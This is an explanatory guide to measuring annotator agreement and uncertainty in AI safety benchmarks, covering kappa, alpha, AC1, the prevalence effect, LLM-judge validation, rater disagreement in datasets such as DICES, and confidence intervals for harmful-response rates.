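Fleiss' kappa scores each item by the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators call a response harmful and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33. $A_o$ is the average score over all items. The expected agreement is the sum of the squared pooled label shares, as in Scott's pi, so Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Randolph's kappa and AC1 extend to more annotators in the same way, with the same $A_o$ but their own formulas for expected agreement.

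Fleiss' formula doesn't use the annotators' identities, so different people can label different items, but every item must have the same number of labels. It would suit *HarmThoughts*, where two teams of four labelled separate traces.

Krippendorff's alpha allows that number to vary. It is written in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole set, without putting the first one back. The example has 400 labels, of which 18 are "harmful" and 382 "harmless":

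$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 18 \times 382}{400 \times 399} = 0.0862, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.05}{0.0862} = 0.420$$

Scott's pi for the same labels is 0.418. It differs slightly from alpha because alpha assumes labels are drawn without replacement, and the difference shrinks as the number of labels grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing coefficients, equates alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa, but alpha pools both annotators' labels, as Scott's pi does. Alpha and kappa can differ noticeably if one annotator is much more likely to label items harmful.

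Alpha can include items with different numbers of labels, but each item needs at least two so that there is something to compare. In the *DANGERLENS* audit, alpha would describe only the 100 pairs with two labels. Alpha also can't correct for the reason a label is missing. If annotators skip the responses they find hardest, the remaining labels will show more agreement than a complete set would.

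### Ordered scales

All the calculations so far treat one disagreement as being as serious as any other. On an ordered scale, such as safe, partly harmful and harmful, researchers may want to penalise a two-step disagreement more than a one-step one. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version of kappa that does this. Each pair of labels gets a weight, $w_{kl}$, which is zero when the labels match and grows with the distance between them. If $o_{kl}$ is the observed share of items with labels $k$ and $l$, then:

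$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, o_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, p_{Ak}\, p_{Bl}}$$

Suppose two annotators sort 100 responses on that three-step scale. They agree on 50 safe, 14 partly harmful and 12 harmful responses. They split between safe and partly harmful on 16 others, and between partly harmful and harmful on the remaining 8. In both groups, each annotator gives the harsher label half the time. Ordinary kappa is 0.58. Linear weights treat a one-step disagreement as half as serious as a two-step one, which raises kappa to 0.68. Quadratic weights treat a one-step disagreement as a quarter as serious, which raises kappa to 0.79.

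The weights reflect a judgement about how serious each disagreement is, so researchers should choose them before they see the results. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for mapping and satellite data on several scales. On the access and deployment scale, every disagreement was between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912. The paper reasonably treats these disagreements as minor. The same gap would matter far more in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where the cutoff between harmless and harmful fell between 2 and 3, so a disagreement between those scores changes the final label, while a larger one between 3 and 5 doesn't. A benchmark that reduces a scale to harmful or harmless therefore also needs a coefficient calculated on those two labels.

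Krippendorff's alpha can also use weights, in the form of a distance between each pair of labels, so it is the usual choice for an ordered scale with several annotators or missing labels. AC2 is the weighted form of AC1.

### The prevalence effect

Now suppose that about half the 200 responses are harmful. The annotators agree on 95 harmful and 95 harmless ones, and each calls 5 others harmful. They still agree on 95%, but each has now used both labels equally often, so Cohen's formula expects only 50% agreement. Kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.90:

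| Measure | 4 agreed harmful, 186 agreed harmless | 95 agreed harmful, 95 agreed harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.945 | 0.90 |

This is the prevalence effect, also known as the kappa paradox. It occurs even when the annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose two annotators each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and make their errors independently. They will agree on 90.5% of responses however common harm is, but the other measures change:

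| Truly harmful | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% |
| 3.5% | 0.37 | 0.89 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 19% |

Careful annotators can therefore get a low kappa on rare harms, and kappa alone can't show which of two studies had better annotators if their shares of harmful responses differ. Partly for this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing an automated judge by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rather than by an agreement coefficient. Balanced accuracy requires known true labels, which aren't available when two annotators' labels are still being checked.

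When one annotator gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero however often the other annotator agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that gathers AI harms from social media comments, because the annotators judged most of the sampled outputs correct. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute on which raters agreed about 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed about all 14, which must be an error because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The only exception is when both raters used the same single label throughout, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

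The effect can also give the same annotators a high agreement score on one question and a low score on another. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, attributes low kappas on several quality scales to the dominance of one rating on each scale. Linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 on a count whose values were well spread out.

### Whether to replace kappa

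Many researchers respond to the prevalence effect by reporting AC1. Gwet argued for it using 125 cases that two raters had sorted into "+" and "−". The raters agreed on 118 cases (94.4%), yet Scott's pi was −0.03, which Gwet considered contrary to intuition. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases belonged to one class and each rater guessed 5% of the time. The true reliability, as Gwet defined it, was about 0.95. AC1 came within 1% of it on average, while kappa fell short by 32% to 39%. AC1 also varied less from sample to sample, which is an advantage in small studies.

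However, all 118 agreements in Gwet's example were on "+". One rater used "−" twice and the other used it five times, but never for the same case. If "−" meant "harmful", the raters wouldn't have agreed on any harmful response, and the AC1 of 0.94 wouldn't show this. Artstein and Poesio defend low coefficients in such cases because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, raters can agree often without telling them apart.

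They also show what kappa measures when a class is rare. Let $\delta$ be the share of items that both annotators put in the rare class, and $\varepsilon$ the share that each puts there alone. If the two annotators use the rare label equally often, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\delta+\varepsilon)}$$

The first fraction is the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. The second is tiny when the class is rare. In the worked example they are 0.444 and 0.026, and their difference is the kappa of 0.418. Kappa is low here mainly because the annotators agree on fewer than half of the responses that either of them calls harmful, which people building a safety benchmark need to know.

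Gwet's simulation favours AC1 partly because it makes the same assumption about guessing as AC1. The simulated raters are always right unless they guess, and when they guess, they choose each label equally often. This model doesn't cover a safety annotator who confidently overlooks a disguised threat. Even in the simulation, about a third of each rater's labels for the rare class were wrong, so a kappa of roughly 0.64 doesn't seem unreasonable.

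Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 and PABAK can be well above zero even when annotators label independently at random. If two people each called a random 4.5% of responses harmful without reading any of them, they would agree on 91.4%. Kappa would be about zero, but PABAK (here equal to Randolph's kappa) would be 0.83 and AC1 would be 0.91. Menzner and Leidner also cite Vach and Gerke (2023), who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing the original measure.

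Reporting AC1 without kappa can hide poor agreement on the rarer label. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding described events and objects in video, had a second annotator repeat its quality checks. It reports AC1 because most items were "acceptable", and concludes that the checks were highly reliable in every domain. For surgery videos, percent agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If the annotators had two labels to choose from, those figures imply a Scott's pi of only about 0.1 to 0.3, allowing for rounding. The annotators may have agreed on many good items but seldom on which ones to reject, and the purpose of the check is to find the items to reject.

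The case for replacing kappa is therefore weak in safety work, where the rare class usually matters most. AC1 is still useful as a second figure, particularly in small samples, where kappa is erratic. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with percent agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Otherwise researchers can calculate several coefficients and publish only the highest.

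### Agreement on each class

A more direct way to deal with prevalence is to report agreement separately for each class. If both annotators call $a$ responses harmful, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one or only the other calls harmful, agreement on the harmful class is:

$$\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

In the worked example, the annotators gave 18 "harmful" labels between them, and 8 of those were on responses that both called harmful. Agreement on the harmful class is therefore 8 out of 18, or 44%. On the harmless class it is 372 out of 382, or 97%. These two figures show that the annotators are consistent about harmless responses and inconsistent about harmful ones, which neither the raw agreement of 95% nor the coefficient of 0.42 shows on its own.

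In the balanced example, agreement is 95% on both classes. Class-specific agreement therefore also depends on prevalence, as the earlier table of equally skilled annotators shows. Class-specific agreement isn't corrected for chance either, although two people who each labelled a random 4.5% of responses harmful would reach only about 4.5% agreement on that class. If a study publishes the four counts behind these figures, readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.

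Separate figures become more important when annotators can tick several types of harm for one response. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators chose from 31 types of bias for each news sentence. For one sentence, the first annotator ticked two types that neither of the others ticked, and the other two agreed on two types but not on a third. Average agreement was still 89%, because all three left most of the boxes empty. Adding more irrelevant types to the list would have raised it further.

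### Two people and a judge

Mishra and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against two people. The two people and the judge each labelled the same 1,050 responses, 150 from each of seven models. All three gave the same label to 948 responses (90.29%).

Fleiss' kappa uses agreement between pairs instead. The first person and the judge agreed on 1,002 responses, and each of the other two pairs agreed on 972, so the average is 93.5%. The three gave 161, 103 and 163 "harmful" labels, which makes the pooled rate 427 out of 3,150, or 13.6%. The coefficients follow from those figures:

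$$A_e = 0.136^2 + 0.864^2 = 0.766, \qquad \text{Fleiss' } \kappa = \frac{0.935 - 0.766}{1 - 0.766} = 0.72$$

$$\text{Randolph's } \kappa = \frac{0.935 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.87$$

Mishra and colleagues call Randolph's figure the more appropriate one because the labels are imbalanced. But neither coefficient says how well the two people agreed with each other. The counts for each pair do:

| Pair | Both said harmful | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on "harmful" |
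|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 93 | 92.6% | 0.664 | 70% |
| Person 1 and judge | 138 | 95.4% | 0.825 | 85% |
| Person 2 and judge | 94 | 92.6% | 0.667 | 71% |

For the two people alone, Fleiss' kappa would be 0.66. Adding the judge raised it to 0.72 because the judge usually gave the same label as the first person. The higher figure isn't evidence that people agree about harm, since one of the three raters is the system under test. A validation study should report agreement between people first, then compare the judge with each person or with their adjudicated labels.

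The two people disagreed on 78 responses, and the first person said "harmful" in 68 of those cases. Random mistakes would have split more evenly, so the two probably had different thresholds for harm. The first person labeled 15.3% of the responses harmful, and the second labeled 9.8%. How accurate the judge appears also depends on whose labels are used. The first person agreed with 138 of the judge's 163 flags (85%), and the second agreed with 94 (58%).

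The audit also contained a much higher share of harmful responses than the full dataset. The judge flagged 15.5% of the audited responses but only 3.66% of all 41,944, so a simple random sample of 1,050 would have included about 38 flagged responses instead of 163. Because of the prevalence effect, the two people's kappa of 0.664 is probably higher than it would be on the full dataset. If the audited responses are typical of those that the judge flagged and passed, reweighting them to the full dataset's proportions gives a kappa between about 0.46 and 0.65. The range is wide because the published totals don't include how often both people and the judge said "harmful".

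## What agreement and disagreement show

Agreement coefficients measure how consistently people apply a set of labels (reliability), not whether the labels are right (validity). Two annotators who share a misunderstanding will give the same wrong labels, and their coefficient can be as high as if both had been correct.

### Agreement without correctness

Suppose every response has a correct label, either harmful or harmless. When two annotators disagree about a response, exactly one of them is right, and when they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they agree on 95% of responses, as in the worked example, their average accuracy could in principle be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. Their disagreements prove that some labels are wrong, but they could have made many more errors on the responses where they agreed.

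More realistically, both annotators may lack the same knowledge. Suppose that 7 of the 186 responses they both called harmless explain how to use an ingredient of a nerve agent, under a trade name that only a chemist would recognise. The true rate of harm is then 7% instead of 3.5%, but percent agreement is still 95% and kappa is still 0.42. One chemist might reveal the problem, but adding more annotators with the same background wouldn't.

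Instructions can also raise agreement while making the labels less valid. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, and few viewers would accept that grouping. The same mistake could occur in a safety benchmark if annotators had to label a response harmful whenever it contained a word from a list. They would agree almost perfectly but miss every threat that used none of the listed words.

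### Where the usual cut-offs came from

Many papers describe their coefficient with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), in which the statisticians Landis and Koch called a kappa below zero poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to discuss the results of one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed patients with suspected multiple sclerosis.

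The other common standard comes from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. Variables with an alpha above 0.8 are acceptable, and those between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff took these cut-offs from a policy he and his colleagues had adopted for a 1969 study, which was also about television violence. Computational linguists began using them in the 1990s. Krippendorff later wrote that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, but papers that cite the cut-offs seldom assess those consequences.

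Neither standard was based on how much label errors distort a benchmark score, and it is easy to construct a case in which they give the wrong advice. Take 1,000 responses, half of them harmful, and two pairs of annotators who make their errors independently:

| | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses labelled harmful | Kappa | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10% | 10% | 0.64 | 50% |
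| Second pair | 10% | 0% | 0.82 | 45% |

The second pair's agreement is in Landis and Koch's top band and above Krippendorff's higher cut-off, but each annotator underreports the rate of harmful responses by five percentage points. The first pair's agreement is below even Krippendorff's lower cut-off, but its annotators report the correct rate on average because their errors cancel out. They cancel only because half the responses are harmful. If 2% were harmful, the same annotators would report about 11.6%.

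The bands also don't account for the prevalence effect. If the share of harmful responses fell from 50% to 1%, the rating for the equally skilled annotators in the previous section would drop from "almost perfect" to "slight", even though they made no more mistakes. A benchmark's developers would learn more by estimating how much the score changes when they replace one annotator's labels with the other's.

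### Why annotators disagree

Low agreement can result from careless work, vague instructions, a sample full of hard cases or real differences of judgement. These causes need different remedies, and one can't distinguish them from the agreement coefficient alone.

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. When building DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) dropped 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. If those 19 had stayed in and clicked "safe" or "unsafe" at random, a conversation that everyone else considered safe would have had about 8% "unsafe" votes, which could easily be mistaken for a minority opinion.

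Some filters can remove sincere raters too. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the DICES ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* and describe how the team looked for unreliable raters. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, which a careful person with an unusual view would also do. The team reduced this risk by inspecting each suspect's answers by hand before removing anyone, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error. One option is to show raters some of the same items again a week later, since careless raters will often contradict themselves and people with a settled view should mostly repeat their answers.

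Vague instructions are harder to spot, because annotators may each apply their own reading consistently. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks in which a system receives a picture and a written change to it, and must find the picture that matches both. They had nine researchers judge whether each of 50 test items was valid. Fleiss' kappa was 0.456, and all nine agreed on only 44% of the items. The most common fault was an "overly broad" query. The instructions set a minimum number of matching images for this fault, but the word "plausibly" left annotators to decide which images matched, and kappa for the fault was only 0.447.

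Agreement was lower still when Attimonelli and colleagues required annotators to name exactly the same faults. Some of that drop was inevitable because this is a stricter test, which two people fail if they agree that an item is invalid but name different faults. In such an audit, the share of invalid items is therefore more dependable than the breakdown of their faults, but anyone who wants to repair the items needs the breakdown.

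Researchers can measure the effect of instructions by varying them. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), which collected offensiveness ratings from around the world, gave half of its participants a definition of extremely offensive language and left the rest to use their own. If agreement is much higher among people who receive a definition, much of the disagreement among the others was about what "extremely offensive" means.

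### Hard cases chosen on purpose

Low agreement may also reflect the choice of items. WildGuardMix is a large collection of prompts, labelled safe or harmful, for training safety classifiers. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) searched it for prompts that were hard to label. They trained three classifiers on part of the collection and selected prompts from the rest that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students then relabelled 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels.

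The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55.

The students disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels, but only on prompts on which the classifiers were unsure, so the figure is not an error rate for all of WildGuardMix. The students also disagreed with each other on these prompts. If they used the two labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.55 means that any two of them agreed on roughly 78% of prompts, not much more than the 72.5% on which they matched the original labels. A second group of students might therefore have changed about a fifth of the first group's labels. For 1,050 of the 1,275 prompts, the new label comes from a single student.

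There is some evidence that the new labels are better. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set of labels, and its F1 score on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1.) The gain is small given that more than a quarter of the labels changed, which suggests that many of the changes replaced one defensible answer with another.

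The paper also says that the students' disagreements were mostly between neighbouring points on a four-point scale and did not usually cross the line between safe and harmful. But the two middle points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", are on opposite sides of that line. By the estimate above, about one pair of labels in five fell on opposite sides.

Because the label changes largely cancelled out, the share of harmful prompts rose by only 2.9 percentage points. A benchmark that reports only this share would give nearly the same result with either set of labels, but a classifier that reproduced every original label would be marked wrong on 27.5% of these prompts under the new labels.

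### Differences between groups of raters

Even careful people with clear instructions may judge the same response differently, and DICES was designed to measure this. Its more detailed part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, roughly balanced by age and ethnic group, who each rated every conversation. Raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was recorded as "unsafe".

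The 104 raters who passed the quality checks gave 36,400 verdicts. Just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations only the experts chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the raters' majority did, so the experts' overall unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher.

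A majority label from 104 people is very repeatable, so chance can't explain most of this gap. The experts also write the rating guidelines, which probably makes them quicker to recognise a breach. A benchmark's developers need to decide what they want to measure, because the experts' labels are a better reference for whether a reply broke company policy but a worse guide to how the public would react to it.

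Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters from the United States and India, to test which characteristics predicted raters' verdicts. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself for most groups, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. The researchers estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but the dataset had only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. A benchmark that balances its annotators by gender and ethnicity separately could still miss such differences.

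D3CODE covers many more people but has fewer ratings per item. Davani and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate the offensiveness of English-language social media comments. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 comments on a five-point scale. Agreement was low, even within regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, scores were 0.09 to 0.14 for people in the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 for people in different regions. People therefore agreed only slightly more with others in their region than with outsiders, and most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between regions.

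The choice of comments explains part of this. The researchers chose half of them mainly from comments that had divided earlier annotators, and another 40% because they mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion. The comments about social groups split the regions most. One of these, about whether public support for same-sex marriage changes God's law, was offensive to most annotators in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere, but not in the other four regions.

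Such regional splits are weaker evidence than they seem, because a region's majority could be two people out of three. If everyone everywhere had an even chance of calling a comment offensive, the eight regional majorities would almost never all agree. The agreement scores are more informative because they draw on thousands of ratings, and they suggest real but modest regional differences. Davani and colleagues warn against using their results to set platform policy or to treat one culture's labels as more correct.

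### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about what to do with results like these. Some take the older view that each item has one true label and that disagreement is noise. They combine the labels by vote or discussion, or remove the items that people find hardest. Others regard disagreement as information and want to keep every label, because a vote erases minority views and makes a contested answer look settled.

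Kraus and Kroll argue that the right approach depends on the task, and they use a scale with three kinds of content. If people count the words in a document and get different totals, somebody has miscounted. If they describe an ambiguous picture, good guidelines will settle most cases but not all. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their answers should differ, and reducing those answers to a single label discards what they know. Even then, some of the variation will be error, so Kraus and Kroll also reject the view that every label is equally valid.

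A single way of treating disagreement rarely suits a whole safety dataset. Raters for DICES, for example, judge whether a reply contains demonstrably false claims and whether it incites hatred. Raters who accept a false claim about a vaccine are mistaken, even if they make up 40% of the group, and a doctor's answer should outweigh theirs. But if 40% find a joke hateful, no expert can show that they are wrong about their own reaction. Researchers should therefore decide how to treat disagreement for each question, not for the whole dataset.

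Where disagreement is informative, researchers can replace the single label with a label distribution, the share of raters who chose each option. They can then score an automated judge by how well its probabilities match those shares. One measure is cross-entropy, where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the judge gives it:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

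Suppose 60% of people call a response harmful. One judge puts the probability of "harmful" at 95% and another at 65%. Both judges agree with the majority vote. Their cross-entropies are 1.23 and 0.68, and lower is better, so this measure favours the second judge, whose probability is closer to the share of people who call the response harmful. The best possible score is 0.67, which a judge gets by giving a probability of 60%.

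Raters who click at random spread out the distribution of labels, and if all the raters come from one group, it describes only that group. Estimating the distribution also takes far more labels than a majority vote, because three raters can't show whether an item divides opinion 60 to 40 or 80 to 20.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

A divided vote can also hide that individual raters see merit in both answers. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items whose rating criteria allow several valid interpretations. A rater may think that "harmful" and "harmless" are both reasonable, but most studies make raters pick one. Studies could instead let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The researchers call these selected answers a response set.

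An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three sources of variation in ordinary labels: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the way people choose when they have to pick one of several answers that they find reasonable. It combines them in one equation:

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of people who would hold each response set after careful thought. $E$ contains the probabilities that inattention turns one response set into another. $F$ contains the probabilities that someone with a given response set picks each single answer. The result, $O$, is the distribution of the forced choices that researchers normally collect.

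To see why $F$ matters, suppose that 40% of people accept only "harmful" as a label for a response, 20% accept only "harmless", and 40% accept both, and that nobody makes careless errors. If people who accept both pick "harmful" 80% of the time, 72% of the forced choices will be "harmful". Now suppose a judge accepts the same labels in the same proportions, but picks "harmful" only 20% of the time when it accepts both. It will pick "harmful" 48% of the time overall. With a 50% cut-off, the people's label is "harmful" and the judge's is "harmless", even though they interpret the response identically. A validation study would count this as an error by the judge.

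Researchers can't detect the problem from forced choices alone, because the same 72% could come from people who each see only one reasonable answer. To tell the difference, they need response sets for at least some items. They could also add a third option, "both are reasonable". The "unsure" option in DICES isn't quite the same, because a person can be certain that a response is open to two readings.

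The model simplifies by assuming that all raters are equally prone to errors and resolve ambiguity in the same way. The two people who checked Mishra and colleagues' judge, however, seemed to have different thresholds for harm. The model still distinguishes between firm disagreement and ambiguity, which a label distribution doesn't. An item that splits people into two firm camps can produce the same 60–40 result as one that nearly everyone finds ambiguous. Clearer instructions could settle the ambiguous item but probably wouldn't reconcile the camps.

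### When a policy needs one answer

People who run AI systems object on practical grounds that a filter must either block a response or let it through, even when annotators disagree about it. Developers also need to know whether a model broke the rules, and annotators can't apply a rule consistently if every reading of it is acceptable.

Kraus and Kroll faced such a decision at a technology company that had to choose between two classifiers for blocking controversial questions to a chatbot. On 7,795 test questions, one classifier flagged 87 and the other 1,052, and the kappa between them was 0.09. The researchers took 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the chatbot's users, whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, but the answers leaned towards "yes", so they recommended the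 stricter classifier.

This shows that a team can reach one decision while acknowledging that people disagree. The weak point is validity, because participants said what kind of answer a question called for, not whether the chatbot should refuse to give one. Someone might well think that a question about the ethics of eating meat calls for a value-based answer and still want the chatbot to discuss it.

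Guerdan and colleagues give a more explicit rule for turning the distribution of raters' judgments into a decision. An item counts as harmful if at least a chosen share of people would call it harmful, and they describe that cut-off as "a policy determination". The cut-off might be 20% for a children's platform and 70% for a research tool. Whoever is responsible for the policy, rather than the raters, chooses the cut-off and is accountable for it.

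In one conversation from DICES, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the person returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters considered it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap between the two groups is probably larger than in most conversations.

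A benchmark with five raters per item would get a different label depending on whom it recruited. Five people drawn at random from all 104 raters would have a 66% chance of producing an "unsafe" majority, compared with 86% if all five came from the Black raters and 23% if all five came from the White raters. The published label would not show this difference. A vote should recover the true label if the disagreement is only noise, but here adding more raters from the same group would only make that group's answer more certain.

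Treating the disagreement purely as information doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, either. The distribution is 59% unsafe, 34% safe and 8% unsure, so the reply fails if the cut-off is 50% unsafe and passes if it is 60%. Some of the 35 people who called it safe may have missed the reference to the racist murder of Black Americans. Researchers could explain the reference and ask them again, to separate those who lacked a fact from those who judge the reply differently.

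The case for a single answer is therefore sound, but a small vote is a poor way to get one. If a company had a rule that its chatbot must not respond approvingly to references to racist violence, the reply would be unsafe whatever the vote, and a trained annotator who passed it would be making an error. The distribution of votes would still be useful in writing that rule, because it shows that many people wouldn't see the problem unprompted and that those most likely to see it have the most reason to be hurt by it. A benchmark can publish both the label based on the rule and the raters' original votes, so that users can check how much a model's score depends on contested items like this one.

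## How many items and how many annotators

Most benchmarks report a rate over many items, and a small sample leaves that rate uncertain. In the worked example, 7 of the 200 labelled responses are harmful, which gives an estimated rate of 3.5%. The 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 7.0%, so the true rate could be half the estimate or double it. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity rests on only those 7 harmful responses, and its interval runs from 49% to 97%, so the judge could be missing half of the harmful responses or almost none.

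### Calculating an interval for a rate

Both intervals come from Wilson's formula. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $N$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm \frac{z}{2N}\sqrt{4N\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

Many papers use a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus $z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. With few items or rare outcomes, the formula can give impossible answers. For the judge's sensitivity it gives 60% to 112%, and if the judge had caught all 7 harmful responses, the margin would be zero. The formula calculates the margin as if the observed share were the true one. Wilson's formula instead calculates a separate margin for each possible true share, and includes every share that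 would make the observed result reasonably likely.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such formulas on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, even on the smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, did as badly as the simple formula's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items or 15 human labels. If the same minimum applied to harmful responses alone, the 7 in the worked example would be too few to estimate sensitivity.

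When a model is safe, the simple formula's mistakes also tend to understate the harm. If 3.5% of a model's responses are harmful, the simple interval would lie entirely below 3.5% in about 8% of random samples of 200, and entirely above it in only about 0.5%. Wilson's interval would miss the true rate in about 3% of samples, mostly by overstating the harm.

For planning a study, the simple formula is good enough. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ on either side, researchers need about this many items:

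$$N = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a rate of 3.5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,300 responses. Getting within half a point takes about 5,200, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. Estimating a sensitivity of 86% to within ten points takes about 47 harmful responses. At a harmful rate of 3.5%, a random sample would need about 1,340 responses to contain that many. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a harmful rate of 3.5% and one with a rate of 2%, researchers need about 1,860 responses from each. They need somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

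All these figures depend on the items being independent. Benchmarks often contain several variants of one request, and a model that complies with one variant will probably comply with the others. Suppose the 200 responses came from 50 requests with four variants each, and results for variants of the same request had a correlation of 0.5. The sample would then be equivalent to only 200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent responses, and the interval for the harmful rate would widen to about 1.2% to 10.1%. Clustered standard errors are meant to correct for this, but Bowyer and colleagues found that they also give unreliable intervals on small tests.

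### When a check finds no errors

A hand check of 40 items that finds no errors still allows an error rate of about 7.5%. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $N$ random items is $(1-p)^N$. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 40 items, the exact limit is 7.2%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a more cautious alternative to Wilson's, normally leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the limit to 8.8%.

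The rule shows that a small audit of the judge's passes can establish little. If people read 50 of the 9,200 responses that the judge passed and found none harmful, up to 6% of the passes could still be harmful. That is about 550 responses, more than the 350 harmful responses estimated in the worked example for the full set. To lower the limit to 1%, people would have to read 300 passed responses and find none harmful.

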